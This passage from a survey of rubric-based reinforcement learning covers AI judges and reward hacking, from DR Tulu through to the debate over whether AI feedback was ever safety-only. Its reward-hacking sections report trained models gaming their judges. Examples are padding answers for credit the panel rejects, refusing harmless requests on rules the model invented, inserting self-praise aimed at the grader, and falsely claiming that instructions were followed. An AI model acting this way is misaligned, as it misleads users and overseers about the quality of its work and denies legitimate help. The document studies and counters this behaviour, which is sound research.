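The code experiments in *RLAC* used mostly short, self-contained problems. A software agent that changes a large codebase can pass all the tests and still leave code that is hard to maintain. Moonshot uses judges to train its coding agents, but *RLAC* is only weak evidence about how much a judge helps with large codebases.

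### Research reports and evolving rubrics

A research agent searches the web, reads papers and writes a long report with citations. A rubric written before training may leave out facts that the agent later discovers, and its author can't foresee every shortcut the agent will learn. *DR Tulu* therefore adds criteria to the rubric during training.

Before training, a program runs a web search for each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 uses the results to write an initial set of criteria, which stays in use throughout training. At each training step, the policy writes several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the material the policy found and the existing criteria, then proposes new criteria. Some of these reward useful information that only some of the reports contain, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word so that the citations match their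 sources. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

A program removes any new criterion on which all the reports get the same score, since it has no effect in GRPO. It then ranks the rest by how widely their scores vary and keeps only the top ones. Variation doesn't measure importance, so a minor point that half the reports miss will rank above an essential one that nearly all of them include. Permanently keeping the first set of criteria gives some protection against this.

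The model, DR Tulu-8B, started as Qwen3-8B. It was first trained to imitate 16,000 examples, mostly of research by GPT-5, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, including 4,000 from the dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built for medicine and science. Its average on four report benchmarks rose from 31.9 to 53.9 after imitation and to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product, averaged 64.9, but it was tested on only 100 questions on two of the benchmarks because of the cost.

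About a third of the total gain thus came from the rubric rewards, and changing the rubrics during training contributed only a small part of that third. Training with only the initial, search-based criteria gave results at most 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training went on. In a shorter experiment that started from an average of 54.7, using one general rubric for all questions barely changed the score, to 54.8. Criteria that a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and criteria based on a web search raised it to 56.7.

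The rewards worked without a stronger judge. When the original Qwen3-8B both wrote the criteria and graded the reports, the average score rose from 53.9 to 58.3 over 1,000 steps, compared with a rise to 59.6 with OpenAI's models. Qwen3-8B could train a better version of itself because it had the search results and several reports to compare. Its weights also stayed fixed, whereas in Mei and colleagues' experiment the policy wrote its own rubrics while it was being trained, and training collapsed.

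Training on reports also raised average accuracy on three sets of short factual questions from 58.0% to 61.3%, although the reinforcement learning stage included no such questions. GPT-4.1 graded the answers by comparing them with known answers, which leaves much less room for the judge's preferences to affect the scores.

### Starting from the evidence

*DR Tulu* starts with a question and works out what a good report should contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, gather the evidence first and then write a question and a rubric that fit it, because you can't tell from a question alone what evidence exists.

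A model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and divides it into a tree of narrower and narrower questions, retrieving documents for each. A tree about coral bleaching might branch into causes, recovery and prevention, with recovery divided further by species. The model keeps a question only if the retrieved documents can help answer it. It uses the narrowest questions to select the facts that a report should include, and it merges the branches into one overall research question. The rubric has about seven criteria, some for facts and others for comparison or reasoning.

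Another model, GPT-5.1, checked the results and revised 91.5% of the 9,064 question-rubric pairs that the researchers kept. Replacing GPT-5.1 with the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed the trained agent's average, from 67.1 to 67.0. Without any revision, the average was 65.6.

During training, a judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4. The total reward for a report $y$ is

$$R(y)=0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+0.2\,R_{\text{cite}}+0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

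where $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the weighted average of the criteria, $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required structure, $R_{\text{cite}}$ the quality of the citations and $R_{\text{search}}$ sufficient use of the search tools. If a report scores 0.6 on the rubric, 0.5 on citations and full marks on the rest, its reward is 0.7.

An agent can earn 0.3 of this reward for format and searching without writing anything true. This matters less once all the reports for a question get full marks on those parts, because their rewards then differ only in the rubric and citation scores.

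Zhu and colleagues also started from Qwen3-8B. After brief training on 200 example questions, their agent averaged 60.8 on three report benchmarks, and reinforcement learning with rubric rewards raised this to 68.3. They compare it with an earlier version of DR Tulu-8B, which averaged 68.2 but took about 9,700 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, 13 times their 750. The hardware and search tools also differed, so the number of reports written during training is a better measure of efficiency. DR Tulu-8B wrote 486,400, about seven times as many as their agent's 71,680.

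The final DR Tulu-8B did better than either, averaging 69.8 on the same three benchmarks, but took 27,000 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues' agent reached 69.4 when they doubled the number of training questions. So starting from the evidence seems to greatly reduce the training needed, but there is no sign that it produces better reports.

To test whether the evidence tree mattered, the researchers kept the training questions and replaced the rubrics. After 75 steps, the agent averaged 67.1 with the original rubrics, 64.8 with criteria a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 with criteria based on a search. In *DR Tulu*, criteria based on a search had done better than criteria written without one. The two methods differ by only 1 or 2 points in each study, so their order may depend on the questions or on chance.

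Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly by changing three to five facts, such as names and dates, in each of 750 of the agent's reports. With rubrics from evidence trees, the judge scored the true report above the altered one 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics based on a search. The agent had trained on evidence-tree rubrics, so its reports may have been especially rich in the kind of facts those rubrics check. Even so, one would expect a judge to miss fewer errors when each factual criterion comes from a specific document.

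### Judges that prefer AI-written prose

Fixed checks on prose can measure only things like length and spelling, so a reward for writing depends almost entirely on the judge's preferences. In September 2026, researchers at Meta tested model judges on computer-science papers. They removed a section from a published paper, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of roughly the same length. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about Meta's blog post on the work, judges preferred the AI-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

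Rubrics made the preference for AI-written sections stronger. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task in the usual way, the AI-written section scored higher every time. The criteria rewarded breadth and fluency, and penalized authors for leaving things out on purpose. Training a model on such a reward would teach it to write more padded, polished text.

Meta's method for fixing this is Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents as a way to make research agents communicate better. The researchers pair expert passages with a model's versions and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher. They then train the writing model on the new rubrics, look for weaknesses in its improved text, and repeat. In a preliminary test on papers not used in the revisions, the expert passages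 initially scored 4.2 points below the model's, but after seven revisions of the instructions they scored 2.76 points above.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B this way, with a larger Qwen model as the judge, and used GPT-5.6 to grade the results. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the trained model reached 9.6 for paper sections on the least favourable of three rubrics. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above the 6.8 of the next-best model tested. Its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta partly blames the limits of the Qwen judge.

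In blind comparisons of sections written for their own papers, Meta's researchers chose the trained model over the untrained one 16 times out of 18. Readers of the stories, also comparing blind, chose the trained model 19 times out of 20. The samples are small, but results this lopsided would be very unlikely if neither group had a preference.

But none of these comparisons included the experts' own writing, so although they are evidence that the trained model writes better than it used to, they don't show that it writes nearly as well as an expert. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless announced on X that the team had "solved the AI slop problem (!)".

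The repair also assumes that the expert's version is better. This is reasonable for most published papers, since authors know what their work is about and what they can leave out. But a rubric can score experts higher for the wrong reasons, such as a habit of human writers that is unrelated to quality, and a model trained on that rubric would imitate the habit. A good test would be to have experts who worked on neither text compare the trained model's version with the original authors' version, without knowing which is which.

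The earlier paper *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) tested a writing reward more independently, though it did not test training on one. It used reward models for writing quality to choose among several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers preferred the chosen text 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point.

### Who graded the gains

In nearly all of these methods, the judge or critic has help that the policy lacks when it writes. It may have the source passage, search results, several reports to compare, or an outside check on its claims. DeepSeek's verifier has no reference solution, but it learned from mathematicians' grades. This help probably matters more than the judge's size, since Qwen3-8B was nearly as useful a judge as OpenAI's models in *DR Tulu*.

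The evidence for the gains varies much more.

| Method | Results graded by a model's judgment | Results checked in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, proofs | 91 league-level problems | Competition proofs graded by mathematicians |
| Bhattarai and colleagues, science | Held-out rubrics | Four tests with known answers |
| Wu and colleagues, code and biographies | None | Programming tests and facts from Wikipedia |
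| *DR Tulu*, reports | Four report benchmarks | Short questions with known answers |
| Zhu and colleagues, reports | Three report benchmarks | None for the trained agent |
| Meta, writing | Scores on the learned rubrics | 38 human comparisons with the untrained model |

The report benchmarks are better evidence than they look in the table, because people wrote or checked their criteria. But a model still grades the reports against those criteria, and the agents were trained on the same kind of model-graded reward.

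Gains are smaller on tests with known answers. In Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment, the score rose by 45.6 points on held-out rubrics and by no more than 9 points on any other test. In *DR Tulu*, reinforcement learning added 11.7 points on reports and 3.3 on short questions. Some of this difference is expected because the tests with known answers are less like the tasks the models trained on. Experts could compare reports from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which is which, to assess how much of the rest reflects real improvement.

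## How trained models exploit judges and rubrics

Many of the gains in research reports and writing are measured by a model's grades, which can rise while the answers get worse. In the earlier example of the baby with a fever, a judge might credit a reply with sending the parent to a doctor when it only mentions doctors in passing. The rubric might also lack a criterion against burying the advice under pages of general information, so even a judge that applies it perfectly would reward a bad reply. Or the policy might learn to write text that impresses judges whatever the question or the rubric.

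All of these are examples of reward hacking, and the stock reassurances of overtrained Constitutional AI models were an early case. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compression. A reward reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so a sound answer and a flawed one can get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier for the policy to produce.

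### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much a judge's errors matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Because only the judges differ, a gap between the training reward and the panel's score can't come from the rubric.

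Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't 25 steps earlier, $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

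| Training run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

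By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the apparent new progress. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, got higher scores from the panel but did no better at avoiding rejected credits, whose share still rose by about 25 points.

GPT-5.4 wrote a reason for each of the 53,447 wrongly awarded credits in the four runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

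The two judges were much closer when grading fixed answers. The researchers compared their judgments with those of medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. This gap of 4 to 6 points grew much larger in training because reinforcement learning makes answers that benefit from the judge's errors more common.

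The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on the same test, hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits they rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. They used the medical run with the strong judge, so judging errors were relatively rare. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

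In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also scored several qualities from 1 to 7. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

Overall quality in medicine fell by more than twice as much with the weak judge. The science run with the strong judge did best of the four, with a loss of 0.31 points, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

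The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Nobody can list every way in which an answer might be misleading or bloated, even if they can list what a good answer should mention. The evidence is only a correlation, though, since the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties.

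The judging instructions are also a reason to discount the 78.4% somewhat. When judging without a rubric, the panel was told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it works against the kind of answer that the training produced.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made similar comparisons in four fields, with two judges. In medicine, the judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, and the researchers don't know why training didn't harm writing too. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. So judging without the rubric isn't neutral, and a result that depends on one such judge is weak evidence. The medical result is more reliable because both judges and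 Mahmoud's panel agree on it.

Mahmoud's group attributes the problem to missing criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* to adding up the criteria one by one. Both explanations can be true, since regrouping the same criteria recovered only part of the loss in medicine and gaps in the rubric may explain some of the rest. Training on the same prompts doesn't necessarily do damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on ready-made good answers, its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3.

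### Answers that please judges in general

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Meta that used GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the gold standard. The model scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores, using about 164,000 examples.

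Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO. Each judge supplied the reward for training three small chat models.

Judges that didn't reason failed at every size. Most policies trained against them eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. With a larger judge, the gold-standard score peaked higher and collapsed later, but it still collapsed.

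The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters did not solve the problem, although policies trained on them also scored increasingly well with the gold standard. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers inspected 100 examples from a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It consistently refused harmless requests on the basis of rules it had invented, and added text aimed at the grader, including praise for its own answer.

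These answers also received undeserved high scores from a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored about 90% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and slightly below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86%, about level with o3. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to warn against such answers, without success.

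The reasoning judges probably learned GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that reasoning to imitate, the policies fooled only the judge they were trained against and scored poorly with the gold standard. Tests on fixed answers did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, slightly below the largest non-reasoning judge, which scored 87.8.

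The result is a problem for anyone who uses a second, stronger judge to detect reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues could detect it because the training reward rose while the panel's score stalled, but in this experiment the two scores rose together.

Liu and Wang (2026) report a milder form of the same behaviour in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Rubric-ARM, a judge they had helped build, which had improved the same model in earlier tests. This time, 56 of the trained model's 541 answers to a test of checkable instructions included an explicit claim that the instructions had been followed, compared with one of the original model's. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its score on a chat test graded by a model rose by 9.1 points, or 2.5 after a correction for style.

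Judges can also be fooled when they have a reference answer to compare against. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that even leading models sometimes marked near-empty answers as correct, and that training a judge on such cases reduced the problem.

### Checking criteria with code

Several developers give as much of the grading as they can to a program, because it can't be swayed by flattery. Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, using a language model to extract a value from each answer and a program to compare it with the target. Adding the program reduced undeserved credit from 15.1% to 11.5% on answers that reasoned about a question but never gave a final choice, and from 21.2% to 18.0% on answers designed to attack the judge.

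Accuracy on ordinary answers was 95.3% without the program and 95.0% with it, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the benefit. Hiding the target from the model that extracts the value helped about as much. When that model could see the target, the two rates of undeserved credit were 15.7% and 22.4%.

Extraction remains a weak point because a language model can report a value that the answer never gave. On the attacking answers, criteria with a program check received undeserved credit 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for criteria left entirely to the judge. The two groups contain different kinds of criteria, so the difference doesn't show that the program makes grading less reliable. Still, a criterion can be exploited even when code performs the last step.

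Liu and Wang let the judge write and run short programs. In one test, a user asked for a reply containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. The judge counted 16 in one reply and 13 in the other and chose correctly in all six runs, whereas Rubric-ARM, which only read the replies, chose wrongly every time.

Their reward also puts firm requirements ahead of everything else:

$$S=h+\frac{\bar p}{101}$$

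Here $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer meets, and $\bar p$ is its average score on the general principles, each scored from 0 to 100. The second term is always below 1, so high scores on the principles can't make up for a broken rule. For example, an answer that meets three hard rules and scores 10 on every principle gets about 3.1, while one that meets two rules and scores 100 on every principle gets about 2.99.

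The best-known symptom largely disappeared in policies trained with this judge, which made at most two explicit claims of compliance in the 541 answers. They followed all the instructions on 76.0% of prompts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the rubrics and scoring method also changed. The policy trained with the older *OpenRubrics* judge, which has no tools, made only one such claim and scored 75.0%. That judge was less accurate than Rubric-ARM on judge benchmarks, but the policy trained with it was better than Rubric-ARM's.

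Code also can't tell whether medical advice is sound, which is where the damage in Mahmoud's experiment occurred.

### Stronger judges

A better judge clearly reduces judging errors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a weak judge and another with a strong judge. On HealthBench, the weak-judge policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The strong-judge policy reached 0.316. These figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so the improvement remaining at the end was nearly twice as large with the strong judge.

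A stronger judge costs more, and a judge has to grade every answer in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, only for periodic checks.

A stronger judge also doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, and there is no obvious level of strength at which policies stop finding weaknesses. Liu and colleagues gave their largest non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the gold standard, which raised its agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policy still exploited it. Making the judge reason for longer improved results as measured by the gold standard, but the policies had learned to exploit that measure too.

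### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues keep the criteria unchanged but vary which ones count. At every training step, a program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, and all the answers to a prompt are compared on those that remain. The judge still applies the whole rubric at once, so this takes no extra judge calls.

The idea is to weaken the reward for any single trick. Suppose a program removes each criterion with probability $f$, and let $\delta_k$ be an answer's result on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. On average, removal shrinks every answer's lead over the group by the same proportion, which GRPO's normalisation cancels out. But it also adds noise, with a variance of

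$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Two answers might each lead their group by 1 point, the first by a full point on one criterion and the second by 0.2 on each of five. If a program removes half the criteria, the variance of the lead is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce the second answer, which is better all round, more steadily. The researchers offer this as intuition and haven't shown that it happens.

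When an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on science questions with the full rubric, the score Claude gave it peaked at 67.5% and then fell by more than 21 points by step 600, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. With a rubric from which a program had removed about half the criteria, Claude's score fell by 16.4 points, and it averaged 57.4% over the last 200 steps, compared with 50.4% for the full rubric. In medicine, the shorter rubric raised the score by 2 points for this policy and 3 points for a smaller one.

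Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because any remaining duplicate still rewards the same exploit.

Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most lowered Claude's score in medicine from 28.2% to 27.0%. This is a concern for methods like *DR Tulu*, which picks new criteria partly by how widely scores vary, because the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most may be the ones it is learning to exploit.

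Evidence that rewriting criteria during training helps is weaker. In *DR Tulu*, new criteria added at most 2 points, and when Mei's group let the policy write its own criteria, training eventually collapsed. Developers can also find and repair faulty criteria before reinforcement learning begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does.

### Stopping early

In the science run with the full rubric, stopping at the peak would have preserved a score of 67.5%, about 10 points more than dropout's late average. But a developer can't use the training reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the peak.

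Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric $C$ into the policy's own prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$ to question $x$. If $\ell$ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes, unprompted, much as it would with the rubric in front of it.

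In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the reward was still rising. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint at this point scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint on the panel, while the checkpoint with the highest reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below it.

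The gap compares the policy with the rubric's criteria, so it does not measure anything the rubric omits. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

Sometimes exploitation also begins so early that there is little time to stop training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when its medical model was retrained, the model's score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored the score only by preventing the policy from learning much. Liu and colleagues found that such a penalty didn't prevent exploitation of their judges either.

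A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to study when exploitation begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a policy starts exploiting one. They are also testing an AI agent that looks for that moment in training logs.

### Grading by people

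In nearly all these experiments, models graded both the training answers and the final ones. Mahmoud's experts checked the panel on answers from older models, but not on answers from the newly trained policies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also used a model to apply the physicians' criteria. Meta's writing study is an exception because it used blind human comparisons.

None of the experiments measures how much regular grading by people would reduce reward hacking. The best evidence that it would help comes from Liu's group, who found the invented rules by reading answers that two capable judges had rated highly.

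A small blind test with human raters could catch a failure of that size. If people shared the panel's 78% preference for the original medical model, it would win about 39 of 50 comparisons, a result that would occur less than once in 10,000 times if they had no preference. Reliably detecting a smaller preference, such as 55%, takes about 800 comparisons. People also have biases, such as the preference for flattery that Williams found in crowdworkers' choices.

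Developers also have to keep the grades out of training. If they train on the grades, or repeatedly pick the version that scores best, the graders become another judge for the policy to exploit.

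## Whether AI feedback was ever safety-only, and what its spread changes

AI judges have failed in similar ways when grading harm and when grading medical knowledge. Overtrained Constitutional AI models added unrequested reassurances, and a model trained on medical rubrics wrote pages of information and lost the urgent advice. One would expect similar failures if both kinds of training use the same method, even though AI feedback became known as a way to make assistants harmless.

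The claim that AI feedback used to be safety-only could mean that developers used it only for safety, that the model judged only safety, that the method works only for safety, or that only safety improved. Whether it is true depends on which of these is meant. The answer matters for legislation because some proposed rules would restrict AI that improves other AI. Legislators have a reason to exempt AI feedback if it is a safety technique, but if it is a general way to make models better, exempting it could undo the restriction.

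### Purpose, label, mechanism and effect

AI feedback was meant partly for safety from the start. Anthropic's researchers wanted AI to help people supervise increasingly capable models. According to *Constitutional AI*, they also expected less evasive assistants to make later safety work easier, since intensive training against automatically generated attacks would otherwise produce a model that refuses to help with anything. But they wanted to supervise helpfulness and honesty too, and to iterate faster, which is useful to any developer. Within a year, Google's researchers were recommending AI labels for their low cost, and *UltraFeedback* used them to improve open chat models.

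The claim that AI feedback was once safety-only is most accurate for preference labels. In Constitutional AI, a model labelled responses for harmlessness and people labelled responses for helpfulness. But Anthropic chose that division to demonstrate the technique, and its preliminary test of the model judges also covered helpfulness and honesty. A year later, models were labelling summaries, and GPT-4 was rating responses on four qualities that did not include harmlessness.

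The mechanism of AI feedback was never specific to safety. The formula that turns the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" into a label doesn't refer to harm. If a developer replaces the principle with "choose the more concise response" and the harmful prompts with ordinary ones, the same program trains a more concise model. The step from human to machine judgment was also smaller than it looks. *Constitutional AI* points out that ordinary RLHF had already moved in this direction, because its reward comes from a preference model and not directly from a person.

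AI feedback depends on whether the judge can recognise the quality it is judging. In 2022, models could usually pick the less harmful of two responses. In 2026, most leading models did no better than chance at predicting which research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. AI feedback may therefore have been applied to harmlessness first partly because models were already good at recognising harm. Critique and revision are also used outside safety, as in DeepSeek's proof-writing model, which drafts, finds faults and revises. They look more specific to safety because Anthropic used them to produce refusals that a helpful-only model rarely writes.

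It is harder to establish whether the effect was limited to safety. Crowdworkers found Anthropic's assistants significantly more harmless and not much less helpful, and OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards left scores on four general capability tests about the same. Both results suggest that safety training with AI feedback mostly affects safety. However, an assistant that answers a question about careers for women instead of dodging it is also more useful. And when Google's researchers applied AI labels to summaries, the summaries improved in ways that had little to do with safety.

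### Safety first or safety only

Even granting all this about the mechanism, one can argue that the early practice was distinctively a safety practice. The best-known early project used model labels for harm, and its researchers were considering how to oversee systems more capable than themselves. They wrote that their long-term goal was to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones on three tasks, and the AI labels did better only on harmlessness. OpenAI then developed its own version for refusals. Harm also suited AI labels in practice because a developer can write down what an assistant should refuse and how, whereas human labellers had sometimes rewarded evasive or unsuitable answers.

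On this view, AI feedback should be classified by how people used it, even if they could have used it in other ways. That is reasonable, and it fits Anthropic's work in 2022 and OpenAI's in 2024 well.

If scaling supervision succeeds, it can't stay confined to preventing harm. People most need help supervising models on work they can no longer check themselves, such as advanced mathematics, large codebases and long research reports. A model that can check such work can also supply a reward for doing it better. DeepSeek's proof verifier eventually took over the labelling from mathematicians and also supplied the reward for writing better proofs. It is hard to say whether this was oversight or capability training, because the same scores were used for both.

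Anthropic's project was also one of several early attempts to get rewards from a language model. It is fair to call AI feedback at Anthropic and OpenAI "safety-first". Some projects used AI labels only for safety, but the method itself was never limited to that purpose.

### Where judges serve safety now

Anthropic still uses AI feedback for safety, but no longer keeps safety separate from other goals. The company says that Claude uses its current constitution to construct training data, including conversations to which the constitution is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The constitution covers how to be helpful as well as how to avoid harm, so a response might rank higher because it is safer, more honest or more useful, whereas the AI labels of 2022 were for harmlessness only.

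OpenAI's deliberative alignment separated safety feedback from other feedback more clearly, because its judge read a safety policy and rewarded compliance with it. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used separate rubrics for attempts to trick the model, and a general critic that judged safety along with other qualities.

In medicine, the rubrics that developers use to make models more capable contain safety criteria. Shan and Shao list safety with correctness, completeness and clarity as typical dimensions of a rubric. In the example of the two-month-old with a fever, the safety criteria include telling the parent to see a doctor at once and not suggesting that they wait. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric on sodium bicarbonate covers the danger of correcting a patient's blood too fast.

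Including safety criteria does not guarantee a safer model. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* got much worse at meeting physicians' criteria, such as giving clear emergency referrals. A developer aiming for safety has to check that the trained model became safer.

### Sorting feedback by reading the criteria

Every reward favours some principles over others. Anthropic's researchers chose the word "constitutional" partly to make this point, arguing that the developer of a general AI system can't avoid choosing principles to govern it, even if those principles stay hidden. A written rubric at least makes them explicit, so perhaps one could still separate safety feedback from capability feedback by reading the judge's instructions.

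Shan and Shao offer a way to think about this. They treat constitutions and rubrics as one kind of object and describe both with a probability distribution over sets of criteria, $P(\mathcal{R}\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. For a constitution, the distribution is the same whatever the prompt:

$$P(\mathcal{R}\mid x)=P(\mathcal{R})$$

For a rubric, the distribution depends on $x$. Whether a distribution is about safety depends on the content of the criteria and the prompts to which a developer applies them, not on anything in this notation.

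Anyone can read Anthropic's 16 original principles for the feedback model in a few minutes. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics contain about 300,000 criteria, an average of 7.5 for each of about 40,000 questions, and reading them at ten seconds per criterion would take more than 800 hours. *Constitutional AI* was meant to avoid the opacity of human labels, but rubrics written in bulk bring it back, even though each criterion is in plain English.

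An auditor could estimate the share of safety criteria to within about 5 percentage points from a random sample of 400 criteria, provided readers agree on what counts as a safety criterion. But readers may well disagree about criteria such as "Tells the parent to see a doctor at once," which is both a safety criterion and the correct medical answer.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who label training data. They can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Designers can overrule a labeller who only applies their views, but it would be irrational to ignore one who has evidence they lack. Coyne writes about human labellers, but the first two roles also fit AI judges. A judge that applies a company's refusal policy extends the company's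 judgment. A proof grader provides evidence about whether an argument is valid, which doesn't depend on what the company wants.

The criterion about the doctor depends both on whether a fever is dangerous at two months, which is a matter of fact, and on how cautious an assistant should be when it can't examine the baby, which is partly the developer's decision. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and collecting judgments on each in a suitable way. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards came close to this by keeping the safety propositions separate from the preference model for helpfulness. An auditor can't separate these dimensions when a judge reads a whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, the version that worked better for Gunjal and colleagues.

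Even a perfect classification of the criteria doesn't reveal what a rubric trains. GRPO responds only to differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a fraction $p_k$ of the responses meet criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, and that results on different criteria are independent. The share of the variation in reward that comes from the safety criteria, $S$, is

$$\frac{\sum_{k\in S} w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_{k} w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}$$

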